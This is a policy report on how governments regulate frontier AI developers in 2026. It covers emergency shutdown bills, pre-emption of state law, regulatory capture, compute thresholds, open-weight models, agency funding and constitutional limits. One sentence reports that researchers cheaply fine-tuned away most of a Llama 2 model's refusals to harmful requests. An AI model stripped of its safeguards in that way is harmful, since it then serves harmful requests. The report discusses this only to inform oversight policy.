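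The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This limits only what officials can do under that section. The order left older laws in place, and the Commerce Department used one against Anthropic in the same month.

Export control law lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends sensitive technology abroad or shares it with foreign citizens inside the United States. The department can require this of a single company by letter, without asking for public comment, and Congress has exempted these decisions from the usual court review of agency action. A limit on foreign access can amount to a ban on an online AI service, because the developer can't easily check every user's citizenship.

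The government was in effect a gatekeeper for a few weeks, until private negotiations ended the restriction on Anthropic, but it lacked the published standards and deadlines of drug approval. ARI's blueprint describes this as a continuing practice, with the administration "regularly preventing frontier model releases" on unspecified criteria.

### Power to stop a model

Several American bills would give the government a defined emergency power instead. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only if the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the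 order. Each violation could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violations would be crimes.

Unlike a new drug, the model could go on sale without prior approval, and the government would have to prove that it was dangerous. The closest precedent is the FAA's power to ground aircraft.

The emergency power would also be the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk, so the Commerce Department could no longer use export controls for that purpose. It might still be able to use them for another stated reason, such as foreign policy, so the bill would not necessarily end private bargaining over releases.

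Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran's AI Kill Switch Act would instead give emergency authority to the Department of Homeland Security and require developers to keep the ability to slow down or shut off their models (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026), in *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*). In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would impose a *duty of care*, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

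The newest proposal is the SAFE AI Act, which Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published in outline on 19 November. They are still asking for comments on the text. The act would require safety plans and incident reports, and it also includes outside checks, civil penalties and emergency authority to stop dangerous models, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

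### Should federal law replace state law?

The FRONTIER and SAFE AI bills contain similar tools but differ on *pre-emption*, the power of Congress to override state laws. Developers generally prefer one national rule to many state ones. Opponents of pre-emption worry that Congress will replace the only binding safety laws in the country with something weaker.

An early draft of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would have overridden a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. The narrower July bill would stop states from imposing their own duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, which the California, New York and Illinois laws cover. States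 could still regulate how people use AI and protect children from it. The narrower wording gained the support of Public Knowledge, a consumer group, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

However, the July bill sets no end date for pre-emption. If it passed and the new federal office remained short of staff, states could not add stricter rules, though their attorneys general could sue to enforce the federal duties.

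The SAFE AI Act would instead set a minimum and let states go further. In September, ARI (2026) and about 20 other groups asked Senate leaders for the same thing, along with standards written by the government and mandatory independent audits. The Trump administration has opposed some state AI laws in court. Pillsbury notes that the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law on discrimination by algorithms.

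### Tools that lawmakers have left out

None of these measures caps what developers charge, requires them to hold capital against the harm they might cause, or adopts Jayapal's proposal to separate AI models from cloud computing. Europe's new duties for large cloud companies come from competition law. Lawmakers wrote most of the 2026 bills in response to hacking and loss of control, which lower prices or a different owner would not have prevented.

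Nobody has adopted a general licence for developers. The FRONTIER Act comes close in form, since it would require a large developer to file a statement of ownership and pay a fee before building or operating a frontier model. But the registration provisions do not let the Under Secretary reject a developer as unsafe, and the penalty for operating without registration would be only $10,000 a day.

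Lawmakers have chosen the tools that require the least agreement about safety. An agency can demand an accident report without deciding how much risk is acceptable, but it has to decide that before it can set a capital requirement or refuse a licence on safety grounds. The FRONTIER Act would leave much of this decision to private verifiers. The bill has been before House committees since July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by 3 January 2027.

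| Instrument | Borrowed tool | Who is covered | Sanction | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Disclosure, incident reports, inspection, recall | Developers of models with systemic risk | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force; Commission can enforce since August |
| California SB 53 | Disclosure, incident reports | Developers above 10²⁶ calculations, with more duties for large ones | Up to $1 million per violation | In force |
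| New York RAISE Act | Disclosure, incident reports | Large frontier developers | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Enacted; takes effect January 2027 |
| Chinese generative AI measures | Approval in practice | Public services that can influence opinion | Orders to correct or suspend the service | In force |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Voluntary testing before release | Models with advanced hacking ability | None | In force |
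| US export controls on Anthropic | Approval in effect | Anthropic's newest models | Civil and criminal penalties under export law | Lifted |
| White House accord | Audit, internal controls | Companies that signed | None | Voluntary |
| FRONTIER Act | Disclosure, audit, incident reports, registration, emergency orders | Three tiers of frontier developer | Up to $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order | Bill in House committees |
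| SAFE AI Act | Disclosure, outside checks, incident reports, emergency orders | Frontier developers | Civil penalties, amount not stated | Outline |

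## Would regulation protect the largest AI companies from competition?

Critics of AI regulation argue that it would shield OpenAI, Google and Anthropic from smaller competitors. They say audits, safety plans and outside evaluators cost a small company about as much as a large one, so large companies can bear the expense more easily. In their view, large companies therefore ask for regulation, and the regulator ends up serving their interests.

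Some of these premises can be true while others are false. A rule can hurt small companies even if the large ones fought it, and an industry that controls its regulator may use that control to get weaker rules.

### How an industry gains from its regulator

The economist George Stigler gave the best-known version of the argument in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He held that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit, above all for protection from new competitors. Suppose a rule lets ten companies overcharge 100 million customers by $1 each. Each company gains $10 million, so it will pay lobbyists to defend the rule, but saving $1 isn't worth an afternoon of a customer's time to fight it.

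Stigler tested his theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railways wanted low limits because trucks took their freight, while farmers who owned trucks wanted high ones. Limits were higher in states where farms had more trucks, and in states where railways mostly hauled freight over long distances, where trucks threatened them less.

A company can gain from a rule that also serves the public, as a maker of clean engines gains from a limit on pollution. Daniel Carpenter, who later co-wrote the paper on drug-style approval for AI, and David Moss therefore proposed a stricter test for capture than whether a company benefits, in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). They argued that anyone who alleges capture should define the public interest in advance, then show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted, and that the industry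 intended and worked for that shift. Carpenter also described "corrosive" capture, in which companies use their influence to weaken or remove rules.

### A bill of $20 million

Suppose complying with an AI safety law costs every developer $20 million a year, whatever its size.

| Yearly revenue | Share of revenue, no exemption | Share if companies under $500 million are exempt |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 0.04% | 0.04% |
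| $1 billion | 2% | 2% |
| $500 million | 4% | 4% |
| $100 million | 20% | 0% |

Without an exemption, the law could ruin the smallest company but would barely affect the largest. The exemption solves this for the smallest company, but the one with $1 billion in revenue still pays 50 times as large a share of its revenue as the leader. Medium-sized companies may be the leader's most serious competitors. A company just below the threshold would also have a reason to stay there, since another $1 million in sales would cost it $20 million. Legislators can soften this by adding duties in steps, as the FRONTIER Act does.

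Revenue can also be a misleading measure of what a company can afford, because young AI companies are funded mostly by investors. The FRONTIER Act's middle tier starts at $50 million in revenue, but only for companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years. For a company at both minimums, the $20 million bill would be 40 per cent of revenue but 6 per cent of average annual development spending. *Ninety-five theses on AI* argues that safety testing for training runs above $100 million is not a meaningful barrier to entry, because computing costs so much more. That depends on the price of the tests. A $20 million bill would add 20 per cent to the cost of a $100 million run and 2 per cent to the cost of a $1 billion run.

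A regulator can avoid imposing some fixed costs altogether. Under Thomas's charge on computing, for example, a developer that used a fiftieth as much computing as another would pay roughly a fiftieth as much.

### When rules kept newcomers out

The best historical evidence for Stigler's argument comes from American transport. From 1938 the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between states, on which routes and at what fares. Between 1950 and 1974 it received 79 applications to start a major scheduled airline and approved none. The board did not regulate flights within a single state, and in the mid-1970s a flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco cost about half as much as one of similar length between Boston and Washington.

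Starting in 1935, trucking companies needed a certificate from the Interstate Commerce Commission, and existing companies could object to a newcomer's application. Many newcomers bought an existing certificate instead of applying for a new one. When Congress proposed to open the industry to more competition, the truckers' trade association and their union fought the plan, which is good evidence that they wanted to keep competitors out. Congress made entry much easier in 1980, and the number of licensed companies had more than doubled by 1990.

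In both industries, the regulator controlled who could enter and helped to keep prices up. Safety rules did not have the same effect. Airlines still needed safety certificates after Congress began to phase out the board's powers in 1978, but many new airlines started within a few years. This history is therefore a strong argument against entry certificates for AI developers, and a weaker one against safety tests that any competent company can pass.

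The effect of regulation on competition is harder to judge in banking. Americans founded more than 100 new banks a year between 1990 and 2008, but fewer than two a year from 2009 to 2013. Bankers blamed the rules that followed the financial crisis. Robert Adams and Jacob Gramlich, economists at the Federal Reserve, estimated in 2016 that at least three-quarters of the fall would have happened without any change in regulation, because low interest rates and a weak economy had made banking less profitable. Regulation may still explain up to a quarter, but the estimate is uncertain because it relies on a model based on earlier decades, and the period after the crisis was unusual.

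The EU's data protection law, which has applied since May 2018, is a closer parallel to AI regulation because it covers companies of almost every size. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues (2022) found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared around that time, and that the number of new apps fell by half. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg (2023) found that, in the first week, websites dropped about 15 per cent of the outside companies they used for advertising and for measuring their visitors. Most of those dropped were smaller companies, and Google's share grew. Much of this effect had faded by the end of 2018, but it lasted in advertising.

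Websites chose to drop those smaller suppliers, perhaps because a well-known supplier seemed less likely to get them into trouble. An AI law could have the same effect even if it exempted startups. A hospital might prefer a developer that government inspectors had examined, and an exempt startup would have no inspection results to show. Letting exempt companies volunteer for publicly funded inspections would help.

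### When rules let newcomers in

The rule that gave MCI's customers an equal connection to local telephone lines helped halve AT&T's share of long-distance revenue. In 1984, Congress also made it easier for companies to sell copies of older medicines. They had often had to repeat expensive trials, even after the patent had expired, but could now rely on the original maker's evidence if they showed that their version contained the same active ingredient and that the body absorbed it in the same way. Generic drugs have since risen from about 19 per cent of American prescriptions to about 90 per cent.

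An AI regulator could copy this rule. A company that adapts an open-weight model could rely on the original model's tests and test only its own changes. Determining which changes matter would be harder than comparing two pills, but a startup would save most of the cost of testing.

### What the largest companies have lobbied for

Until recently most AI developers opposed regulation, though large companies should welcome it if it mainly protects them. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill that covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. Anthropic had asked for changes and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Fortune (2026) noted in January that some AI companies had cheered when the Trump administration loosened the rules.

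Kevin Wei and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how the industry might capture regulation. The experts worried mainly that companies would obtain weak rules or none. Fifteen mentioned the industry's ability to decide which issues lawmakers discuss, and 13 mentioned direct advocacy. The study recorded these experts' opinions and did not measure how far companies had changed any law.

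Companies have since put more money into elections. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a new political fund with more than $100 million that favoured light regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. This division does not fit Stigler's account of companies united behind one rule, although each company may still be seeking rules that suit its own business.

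### Sacks and Amodei

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, first accused Anthropic in October 2025 of running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and blamed the company for state laws that he said were damaging startups (Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He repeated the charge in August 2026 and again after Amodei published his November plan.

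In August, after an investor criticised Anthropic on a podcast that David Sacks co-hosts, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that the company tries to propose rules that slow the leading developers and help smaller ones (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). Many of the laws it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training, or cover only the most advanced models. Sacks responded by comparing an AI regulator to the DMV, the state offices that license American drivers and are known for long queues. He predicted that models would wait for approval while Chinese developers moved ahead. Kahn sided with Amodei on regulation. He conceded that large restaurant chains cope more easily with food safety rules, but noted that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants.

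Amodei answers the claim about startups well. Anthropic's June framework would cover only large developers, and his November principles also concern frontier companies. He says he wants binding rules because one careless company is enough to endanger the public (Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

The reply does not cover competition among the frontier companies, where the details of the November plan matter. Under one of the plan's principles, a law would moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry. Suppose the leader scores 100 on some index and a challenger scores 90. If the law lets each company gain 10 points a year, the challenger stays 10 points behind for as long as the law lasts. If the law instead sets a ceiling of 110 for everyone, the challenger can catch up. Amodei calls his principles an early outline,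 and legislators could write either version. A limit on yearly gains would protect today's leader much as the Civil Aeronautics Board protected established airlines.

The proposed wait before a developer may use a new model for research would help the leader's competitors. It would apply to models with significantly greater capabilities, so the leader would have to wait most often. Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay to its next model "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart (Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). A compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days could erase most of the leader's advantage.

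Open-weight models are the other gap in Amodei's reply. In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of building web pages, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). An American startup can build on such a model without paying to train one. But if the law allowed American companies to host only cleared models, as Thomas proposes, someone would have to get Kimi cleared, and Moonshot might not try. The leaders would then lose a cheap competitor even if no startup had to pay for an audit. Amodei says he wants rules that leave room for open-weight models while dealing with their particular risks. A regulator could do this partly by testing the most widely used ones at public expense.

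### Does either side's charge pass the test?

Other critics accuse Anthropic of seeking rules that are too weak. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had given to congressional offices. The draft would have let the Commerce Department block a model only by persuading a federal court that the model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe, and no other agency could have suspended one (Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Developers could have paid their own evaluators, who would have needed no licence. Charlie Bullock of LawAI said evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

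*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim (2026)) presents Anthropic's draft bill as a victory for the company's business interests. The draft would arguably have made dangerous models harder to stop than they are now. A more innocent explanation for its court requirement is that the Commerce Department had restricted Anthropic's models in June without publishing a standard. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said that lawmakers had wanted to see the June framework as a bill, and that the draft left out some of what the company would like (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). The company promised to rewrite the part that overrode state laws. By 30 November its CEO, Dario Amodei, wanted any federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further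 in most areas (Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

Sacks's and Hashim's charges don't meet Carpenter and Moss's test so far, because policy hasn't changed: Congress has enacted neither the plan nor the draft. The stalled executive order for an industry-funded regulator is a better candidate for capture, since the heads of Meta and Nvidia reportedly held it up by opposing it. Carpenter and Moss want the public interest defined first, because whether the delay counts as capture depends on the definition. Someone who had defined the public interest as compulsory independent testing could call the delay corrosive capture, while Sacks, who would define it as open competition, would think the public had narrowly avoided a harmful policy.

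Sacks faces a similar accusation. The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) says he steered federal AI policy to the industry's benefit while holding extensive investments in it.

### Concentration with and without a licence

In 2023 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued that licensing would concentrate the industry and make some risks worse. If thousands of products depended on a few licensed models, one weakness could affect them all, and a few companies would decide what AI may say about disputed subjects. They also doubted that governments could enforce a licence for long, because training a model of a given ability keeps getting cheaper.

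The argument that regulation would protect the largest AI companies is strongest against a licence that limits who may train models. No major American bill contains one. The argument is weaker against tests that apply only to the few largest developers, because thousands of businesses already rely on the same products from them. Testing could still act as a licence if it became so slow or expensive that only those developers could pass.

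Leaving the largest AI companies unregulated could also harm competition. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, says that a handful of unrestrained companies racing for customers and investors is likely to lead to the worst outcomes, and opposes letting those companies set the rules. Amodei says AI tends to concentrate economic power because training and running powerful models takes so much computing. If automated research lets a leading company pull further ahead, smaller companies could lose even without regulation.

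*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks would rather rely on product liability than on an approval system. But liability also has fixed costs, because a startup needs lawyers and insurance. One large judgment could bankrupt a startup, while Anthropic could pay it from its reserves. A liability law with no exemption for small companies could therefore favour the largest companies more than an audit law that covers only them.

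### Safeguards against capture

A size threshold protects the companies below it, but it does not stop the companies above it from influencing their regulator. It may make this easier, because a regulator that oversees only five companies hears mostly from those five. Other safeguards address this influence directly.

Public representatives, such as those on FINRA's board, help only if they have staff and information. Many American states fund an office that argues for consumers when electricity companies ask for higher prices. Adam Fremeth, Guy Holburn and Pablo Spiller (2014) found that state regulators allowed the companies lower returns in states with such an office. In 1991, the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite had proposed going further by giving a public-interest group all the regulator's information, a place in its negotiations and the right to sue. For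 AI, some members of such a group would need security clearances.

*Open records* let outsiders see who is asking for what. The public learned of Anthropic's draft bill only through a leak, and a rule requiring companies to publish the legislative text they give to officials would have revealed it sooner. But open records don't give everyone equal influence. Jason and Susan Yackee (2006) studied 40 American rules and found that businesses sent more than half the comments, and that agencies tended to change the rules as businesses asked.

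The evidence on officials who leave to work for the industry they regulated is mixed. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) found that SEC lawyers who later joined firms defending companies against the agency had generally been tougher enforcers, perhaps to show off their skill. A total ban on such moves would keep many of the people who understand frontier models out of the regulator. A narrower rule could bar officials from working for a company they had recently examined, and make them sell shares in any AI company. Legislators would also need to watch how the regulator is funded, since company fees give the industry leverage, as they do at the FDA.

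Dividing duties between agencies can prevent conflicts of interest. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress split the two jobs in 1974. Ramzanali and Lenhart want a single agency to handle both AI safety and competition. Such an agency might tolerate a market of three developers that compete little, because three are easier to inspect than ten. The process for reviewing bank mergers offers a compromise. The bank regulator decides first, but the Justice Department can still sue to stop a merger the regulator has approved. A competition agency with a similar right could challenge an AI safety rule that shut out new developers without making anyone safer.

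## What legal and practical limits would any AI regulator meet?

An AI regulator would face many of the same obstacles whether it was modelled on the FDA, bank supervision or FINRA. It would have to decide which developers to cover, deal with models that anyone can download, and compete for staff with AI companies that pay far more. In the United States, it would also have to satisfy courts that have recently narrowed the powers and independence of federal agencies.

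### Whom to cover

Most AI laws and bills so far set their thresholds by training computation, at 10²⁵ calculations in the EU and 10²⁶ in California and the FRONTIER Act. Belfield (2024) explains in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that legislators use computation as a stand-in for what a model can do, because developers know roughly how much they will use before training starts. They often learn what the model can do only after training it, and by then a thief could already have taken it.

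The computation needed to train a model with a given ability keeps falling as researchers find better methods. Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that for language models it halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model that took 10²⁶ calculations to train. The table shows how many calculations a later developer would need to reproduce it.

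| Time since the first model | Halving every 5 months | Halving every 8 months | Halving every 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 5.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 years | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 3.0 × 10²⁵ |
| 4 years | 1.3 × 10²³ | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 9.3 × 10²⁴ |

Later developers would fall below the American threshold almost at once and, on the middle estimate, below the European one after about 27 months. This has already happened with less dangerous abilities. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several tests of mathematics and programming. R1's base model had taken about 3 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, about a third of the EU's threshold.

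Developers can also deliberately stay below a computing threshold, for example by training a small model on the answers of a larger one. A spending threshold is harder to evade if the law adds up the spending of related companies, but it misses developers who imitate a model cheaply. A capability threshold is tied directly to the danger, but it discourages developers from looking for dangerous abilities, as Ball and Ramakrishnan pointed out. Even an honest tester can miss an ability. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, notes that testers have to experiment with the software around a model to find out the most it can do.

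The best approach is probably to use computing or spending as a first filter and let the regulator add models it finds dangerous. The AI Act works this way. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold, based on evidence such as the model's abilities and number of business users, and can change the threshold without a new law. The FRONTIER Act lacks this flexibility because officials could only raise its thresholds.

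### Models that nobody can recall

Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, no one can recall it the way a drug company collects unsold bottles, or shut it down the way a regulator closes a bank. Running a model also takes far less equipment than training one. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at half a byte each, takes up 500 gigabytes and fits on a single server with eight 80-gigabyte chips. Such a server costs a few hundred thousand dollars, which a small company or a criminal gang could afford.

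Someone who copies an AI model may be able to remove its safeguards. In 2023 Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish spent less than $200 to remove most of the refusals to answer harmful requests from a version of Meta's Llama 2. A regulator that approved the original would have learned little about the altered copy.

Cloud companies are easier to control, because there are few of them and they have a lot to lose. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, describes a separate licence for each stage of a model's life. Microsoft would need one for the data centre, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to release it. Belfield suggests that large data centres should also report how their chips are used, and describes a way to check the reports. An auditor sends a puzzle to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy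 with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is busy, so customers' data stays private.

A foreign developer can avoid a regulator's controls on training by training at home, so the EU regulates access to its market. The AI Act covers any developer that offers a model in the EU, and those based elsewhere usually have to appoint a representative there. If a developer has clearly excluded the EU, then under the Commission's 2025 guidelines its duties pass to any company that builds the model into a product for European customers. The regulator can find that company, although the company may know little about how the developer trained the model.

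Rules for cloud providers and business users would still not reach a criminal who runs a model on a private server. Governments can counter that threat mainly by testing models before developers publish them and by strengthening the systems criminals might attack.

*Mutual recognition*, in which countries accept each other's tests or inspections, would spare developers from repeating tests in every market. American and European drug regulators already accept many of each other's factory inspections. But recognition depends on regulators trusting each other. After the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the European aviation regulator did its own review of the redesigned aircraft and cleared it two months after the FAA. Recognition also requires countries to test for similar dangers, and China's compulsory AI tests mostly concern content.

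Belfield proposes a stronger incentive, modelled on the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. Countries could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their AI rules. He notes that many steps in making these chips depend on one to three companies, while sensitive nuclear goods have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. But he concedes the plan would be much less attractive if better algorithms reduced the need for chips. A country that makes its own chips, as China does, would also have less to lose by refusing.

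### Money and staff

The FDA can spend $7.07 billion in 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget*. The OCC, one of three main federal bank regulators, had about 3,500 staff and a budget of more than $1 billion in 2024. CAISI, which the Trump administration recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, received $10 million, the same amount as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

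These comparisons exaggerate the gap, because the FDA also regulates food and medical devices, and the OCC oversees about a thousand banks. A fairer comparison would use the cost of placing a team of 20, like the Federal Reserve's at the largest banks, inside each of five developers. The Institute for Progress estimates the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year, so the teams would cost $35 million a year, or three and a half times CAISI's appropriation, excluding computing costs.

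The institute estimates that CAISI would need $84 million a year to do all its work under President Trump's 2025 AI plan. The president requested $27 million for 2027, and a House bill would authorise $20 million. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, told a hearing that the real need was closer to $100 million.

Britain's AI Security Institute shows what an agency can do with more money. It has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, which counts a federal loan as part of CAISI's budget. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with their mid-2026 models list several weaknesses that the British institute found, but none that CAISI found.

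Salaries are another problem. The top ordinary federal salary in Washington was $195,200 in 2025, about a fifth of the $1 million that Thomas expects a good engineer to cost. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress that such engineers can easily earn more in business, and suggested recruiting them for short "tours of duty". Federal bank regulators have a more lasting solution, because a 1989 law lets them set their own pay scales and they raise their own money instead of asking Congress for it each year. The Supreme Court upheld a similar funding arrangement for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2024, so Congress could give an AI regulator the same control over its pay and funding.

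### Sixteen models to one rule

An American agency writing a binding rule usually has to publish a draft, invite comments, answer the important ones and explain its final choice. The White House normally reviews major rules too. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined 16 rules and found that they took about four years on average. AI developers can release new models much faster. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 by June 2026 and Fable 5.1 by early September. A developer that releases a model every three months would release 16 models in four years.

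Legislation can be even slower. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, the draft had no rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added them after ChatGPT appeared, and the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026.

Smith considers speed perhaps the most important quality in an AI regulator. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, see slow rule-making as the largest obstacle to approving models before release. Legislators can speed this up by putting lasting duties in the law and leaving the details to documents that officials can revise quickly. For example, a law could require developers to pass the regulator's current test of hacking ability, which the regulator could update every three months. Congress would have to clearly authorise updates made this way, because an American court might otherwise treat each new test as a rule that must go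 through the full rule-making procedure.

Comment periods let outsiders find mistakes and object to favouritism, so a regulator that skips them to save time should at least publish its reasons and invite comments afterwards.

### Is an AI model speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech from government restriction, and courts are especially suspicious of a *prior restraint*, which stops speech before it happens. Requiring permission to release a model might be a prior restraint if the model or its answers count as speech.

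The main precedent on software concerns Daniel Bernstein, a student who wanted to publish an encryption program in the 1990s. The government treated the program as a weapon that needed an export licence. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that its source code, the form that programmers read and write, was protected speech. An appeals panel agreed in 1999, but the court withdrew that decision to rehear the case and the government relaxed its rules, so the question remained open.

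Mark and Scher think courts would probably treat the algorithms used to build a model as protected speech, but not its trained parameters, which are long lists of numbers that nobody reads. They expect courts to protect text that people use a model to create, but not to give the model speech rights of its own. Courts have only begun to consider these questions. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech. The case settled before a higher court could rule.

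A system of approval could survive even if models count as speech, as film licensing did for a time. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court allowed a state to review films before release only if the censor quickly either licensed the film or went to court to prove that the law did not protect it. A judge then had to rule promptly. An AI regulator could adopt the same procedure.

Rules aimed at what software does, such as a ban on models that can break into power grids, are also easier to defend in court than rules aimed at the content of its answers. An American court would almost certainly strike down a ban on models that give the wrong answer about an election. Even disclosure rules carry some risk. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle hate speech and other disputed content. A duty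 to report the results of hacking tests is safer, because companies would be disclosing facts about a product instead of opinions on a political dispute.

The government would have more trouble keeping AI research secret. Mark and Scher think a court would allow this only if publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

### Who decides what the law means

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that judges must decide for themselves what a law means. This ended *Chevron*, the forty-year-old doctrine of deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws. The case concerned a federal agency's rule that herring boats carry observers and pay for them, at up to about $710 a day. The law allowed the agency to put observers on the boats but did not clearly say that herring crews had to pay. The ruling cleared the way for the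 Sixth Circuit to strike down net neutrality.

A law that placed evaluators inside AI laboratories would invite the same dispute if Congress did not specify who pays for them. The FRONTIER Act's undefined phrase "loss of control" would also invite it, because a judge would no longer have to accept the agency's interpretation.

A related rule, the *major questions doctrine*, requires clear permission from Congress before an agency makes a decision of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher conclude that no agency could safely base an approval system for AI on older laws.

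Congress can still give an agency room to adapt. Under *Loper Bright*, a law may leave a decision to an agency, and judges then check only that the agency has stayed within its limits and reasoned properly. A bill could define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations "and any other model that the Secretary finds to be of comparable danger". Judges would probably uphold a well-reasoned finding under that wording, but they would be less likely to let an agency extend a law that mentioned only the number to other models.

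### Who can dismiss the regulator

Many American regulators are commissions whose members the president could previously dismiss only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty. Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the FTC without one in March 2025, and she sued. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for him by six votes to three. *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) overruled a 1935 precedent and held that an agency that enforces a law against private parties uses executive power, so the president must be able to remove its leaders.

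The ruling directly covers only the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) expects it to affect dozens of commissions, because writing binding rules, deciding cases and suing companies all count as executive power. Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent named the SEC, which supervises FINRA, among the agencies whose structure the ruling upsets (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The ruling would also affect an AI commission with power to block models.

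The Federal Reserve is an exception. In a separate case on the same day, the Court protected its governors because of the country's long tradition of keeping interest-rate decisions away from politicians. But Congress can't simply ask it to supervise AI. According to Jones Day's *SCOTUS* (2026), the Court said Congress may not give the Federal Reserve more regulatory powers "that are attenuated from monetary policy". Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether all the Federal Reserve's existing regulatory powers would pass that test, and the answer could affect the independence of bank supervision.

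Congress's one remaining promising option is to create an AI testing office that reports to it, as GAO does. The Court said Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own work. The office could publish its findings even if the White House objected, but an executive agency would have to enforce any order to stop a model. The office might also need separate legislation to get access to the models.

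### When a licence becomes a weapon

Presidents have tried to use licences against critics before. In September 1972 Richard Nixon said in a taped White House conversation that the *Washington Post* would have "damnable" problems renewing its television licences. Some of his allies later challenged the licences of two of its Florida stations. The company kept both licences after long and expensive proceedings.

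The treatment of CAISI has made this fear more concrete. The White House removed its head, Collin Burns, after four days, partly because he had worked at Anthropic. CAISI appears to have tested Anthropic's model days before the Commerce Department restricted the model, but Transformer found that the results had little influence. The outcome instead depended on a contest among presidential advisers and business leaders.

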